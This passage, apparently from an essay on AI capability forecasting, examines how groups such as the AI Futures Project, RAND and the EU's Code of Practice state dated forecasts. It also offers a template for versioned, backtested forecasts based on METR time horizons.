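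Lowering the confidence level, as the IPCC did for its warming projections, gives readers a single number they can bet on. The 50% in the table is about right for this example, where the chance is 43% with equal weights and 50% with weights of 20% on the older trend, 70% on the recent one and 10% on levelling off. However, the new label doesn't show how the probability outside the range is distributed, and someone who has to prepare for early arrival needs to know how much of it lies before August 2028. Forecasters can't always keep the 80% label by widening the range. With equal weights, a third of the probability is on "never", so no range of dates can hold 80%.

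A range of probabilities is useful if the reader's decision has a threshold. If a precaution is justified whenever the chance exceeds 10%, both 53% and 77% justify it, and the dispute about weights doesn't affect the decision. But these figures come from just two sets of weights, and the three models themselves range from 0% to 89%, so a forecast that gives only 53% and 77% may lead readers to mistake them for the limits of what is plausible.

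Scenarios let planners check whether a plan would work in each case, but they don't indicate how much to spend preparing for each. Detail also makes a scenario more vivid and less likely. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and thought specific hypotheses were worth working through even if a particular one was unlikely. Its timeline was close to the lead author's median forecast when they began writing, but titotal points out that by publication none of them had a median of 2027.

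Limiting how far ahead a forecast looks keeps it within the range the record can support best. A two-year forecast, for example, is less than a third as long as METR's seven-year record. But someone planning a four-year project still needs a view of the fourth year and will have to make one up, perhaps by assuming that nothing much happens after the forecast ends.

### How forecasters word their forecasts now

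The AI Futures Project uses several of these forms together. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes its August 2026 forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The project's earlier supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none, so readers couldn't know which assumption the earlier dates reflected. The new condition fixes this, but it also makes the forecasts harder to score, because a milestone that arrived late after a government-imposed pause wouldn't count against them.

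The main milestone is an automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group now estimates its date in three ways, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three estimates and gives the most weight to uplift.

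A simplified version of the uplift method shows how much a conditional forecast can depend on one input. If *u* is the present speed-up and *D* the doubling time of the gain *u* − 1, the wait for a speed-up of 20 times is

$$\text{wait}=D\log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, uses *u* = 2 and *D* = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or a date around May 2028. A survey of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. The low end of a METR study, 1.04, would delay it to spring 2030. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thinks its study underestimated the effect. Even so, varying only the present speed-up across these estimates moves the date by more than two and a half years.

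Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weak support because he chose the inputs for all three, and the methods share the rest of the group's model, so an error in the shared parts would affect them all. The group acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

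Another of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, lowered his probabilities to allow for flaws in the model. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. The adjustment would be easier to judge if he had stated the assumptions behind it, because someone who disagreed could then dispute each one. For example, the new figures would follow from a 20% chance that the model is unsound and, if it is, a 20% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035.

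The group also explains its revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, three months after the group had published its model. The reasons included METR's new task suite, results for newer AI models and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential with his four-month doubling time, that change brings his forecast forward by about six months. The update lists the change separately, so readers who trust measurements more than impressions can discount it.

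More data won't necessarily narrow a long-range AI forecast. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that the uncertainty could grow if progress turned out slower than expected, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.

In RAND's 2026 review, which relies less on dates, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to construct scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want agencies to choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Finally, they want forecasts to answer conditional questions, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell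 whether a policy would change that chance.

Their other five recommendations are about producing better forecasts:

- a wider range of methods and disciplines
- independent tests of influential models
- continuous evaluation of AI capabilities outside the leading companies
- faster monitoring, in case major changes come in the late 2020s
- better tracking inside AI companies of how much AI research AI already does

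The advice on triggers is the most useful for someone who distrusts long-range percentages, because it replaces a forecast with an observation. But someone must be able to make that observation in time. A trigger set at several weeks of work, for example, needs longer tasks than those in METR's January 2026 suite. The recommendations rest on argument and on experience in other fields. RAND didn't test whether officials make better decisions with scenarios than with probabilities.

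### What the EU asks developers to state

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks AI developers to forecast their own progress. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one above the highest the model has reached. For each risk with such tiers, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached.

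Developers may give the estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must justify the estimates and state the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. They must also use their best efforts to gather relevant information after a model's release. They reassess the whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if something prompts a review, and any update needs a version number and a list of changes.

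This covers much of what a reader needs, except the confidence level. A range like "between 2027 and 2029" seems to satisfy the wording, but without one, nobody could check afterwards whether such ranges were well calibrated. Developers also influence both sides of the comparison. They decide where the next tier begins, with a more distant tier giving a later date, and when to train the model that would cross it.

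The European Commission's Code also requires developers to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the uncertainty of their assessments, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer whose last two models crossed a tier a year earlier than expected would have a clear reason to widen the margin.

The Code is voluntary, though the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories discuss how to apply it in a taskforce chaired by the EU's AI Office. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the office explained at the July 2026 meeting how data on the use of released models can support risk assessment. If signatories also gave probabilities with their dates, within a few years their estimates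 would supply some of the resolved forecasts that the field lacks.

### Should a flawed model guide decisions?

titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual justification or to match existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and thinks the *AI 2027* timelines model fails on both counts. The critique objects most to people making life decisions on the strength of the model. It recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and advises against actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

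The AI Futures Project accepts that the critique found some mistakes but denies that they make the model bad. In a disclaimer added to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* in December 2025, the group wrote that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. It considers this unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland also argues that publishing a model lets others see and correct the reasoning. Other defenders add that doing nothing also relies on a forecast, usually an unstated one.

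The record supports the claim that people can correct an explicit model, as they did with this one. Even the curves in titotal's critique have become easier to judge. The critique showed six curves that arguably fit the data in mid-2025. Two of them reached an 80% time horizon of 1.5 months (about 250 hours) in mid-2026, three reached it in mid-2027, mid-2029 and 2031, and one never did. By May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 3.1 hours, about six doublings short, which rules out the two mid-2026 curves. One of those was the accelerating curve from *AI 2027* with one forecaster's central values. The other four still range from mid-2027 to never.

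But a correction only helps readers who hear about it before they act. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks, and the disclaimer came eight months after publication.

Whether a flawed model should guide a decision depends on how the decision uses it. Suppose that a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if a dangerous AI system existed. The safeguard is worth having once the probability *p* of such a system satisfies

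$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

If the safeguard costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%, so the safeguard has to be working by the 10% quantile of the arrival date. Suppose also that the dangerous system has a time horizon of 2,000 hours and that a government agency needs 15 months to build the safeguard.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 only | August 2028 | May 2027 |
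| Equal weights on three models | March 2028 | December 2026 |
| Weights of 20%, 70% and 10% | November 2027 | August 2026 |

Depending on the forecast, the agency in October 2026 could wait seven months, could wait two, or would already be late. None of these forecasts has a track record this far ahead, so titotal's standard would rule them all out, but the agency still has to choose a date. In this case, the defenders are right that the agency can't avoid relying on a forecast, because waiting until May makes sense only if the slower trend is right.

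titotal's advice to avoid actions that could go badly wrong is still useful, because it shows which mistake to prefer. If the agency starts seven months early, it pays for the safeguard sooner than necessary. If it starts too late, it risks a loss ten times as large. The same reasoning favours caution in the other direction if the action is expensive and permanent, such as closing down an industry or giving up a career. Someone can correct the model later, but not the decision.

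By contrast, the agency does not need a long-range forecast to decide on a scheme for reporting AI incidents, so the quality of the model does not matter. If the scheme costs 1 a year and prevents 2 a year in harm from AI systems already in use, it is worth having whether the 10% quantile is 2027 or 2060. Sarma and colleagues identify other decisions of this kind, including investment in innovation, which they would continue whatever the timeline, and changes in workforce policy, which can wait until effects on jobs are observed.

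### A template

Costa calls a defensible dated forecast "a claim about a versioned measurement system". A forecast should therefore specify the test as precisely as the date. The table shows a template filled in for the one-year time horizon.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | First AI system with a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tasks. Unresolved if METR can't measure reliably at that length. |
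| Data version | METR's Time Horizon 1.1, cheating counted as failure. Starting value: Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. |
| Fitting window | 2019 to 2025, and 2023 to 2025 |
| Candidate models | Random walk at the pace since 2019; random walk at the pace since 2023; growth that levels off below 2,000 hours |
| Weights and reason | Main: equal, because the record is too short to separate the models. Alternative: 20%, 70% and 10%, because growth sped up in 2024 and METR has not measured a plateau. |
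| Quantiles, main weights | 10%: March 2028. 50%: July 2030. 90%: no date. |
| Quantiles, alternative weights | 10%: November 2027. 50%: February 2029. 90%: no date. |
| Backtest | One forecast, 346 days ahead, from the long-run trend as of early 2025. The result was 1.9 doublings too high for an 80% interval of 1.5 each way. No test at three years or more. |
| Left out | Error in the starting value (METR's range is 5 to 66 hours) and curves that accelerate |
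| Triggers for revision | In February 2027, a longest time horizon below 18 hours or above 126 hours. At any time, a new task suite or scoring rule. |

Switching between the two sets of weights moves the median by 17 months but the 10% quantile by only four. The choice of weights therefore matters less to a reader preparing for early arrival than to one who needs a central date. For the reader preparing for early arrival, the bigger concern is that the forecast omits accelerating curves, which would make the 10% quantile earlier.

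A long-range forecast needs to include its backtest result, even when the result is uncomfortable. A single miss is weak evidence, but readers need to know that the model failed the only available check and that no check exists over the time span they care about.

The numerical triggers come from the models' forecasts for February 2027. The trend since 2019 gives an 80% interval of 15 to 126 hours, and the trend since 2023 gives 18 to 376 hours. A result of 60 hours would fall within both intervals and should hardly change the weights. Above 126 hours, the trend since 2023 deserves more weight, and above 376 hours the forecaster should add an accelerating curve. Below 18 hours, the case for levelling off becomes stronger.

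A change of task suite requires refitting everything, because the 2,000 hours in the target may no longer mean the same thing. Costa calculates that METR would need to test about 31 systems on both the old and new suites to reliably detect a 10% stretch in the scale, assuming the same noise and spread of scores as for the seven systems tested on both of its last two suites.

A forecast also needs a date for routine review, even if nothing triggers a revision. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. Sarma and colleagues note that the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI, needed two updates that autumn because AI capabilities had advanced too quickly for a yearly schedule.
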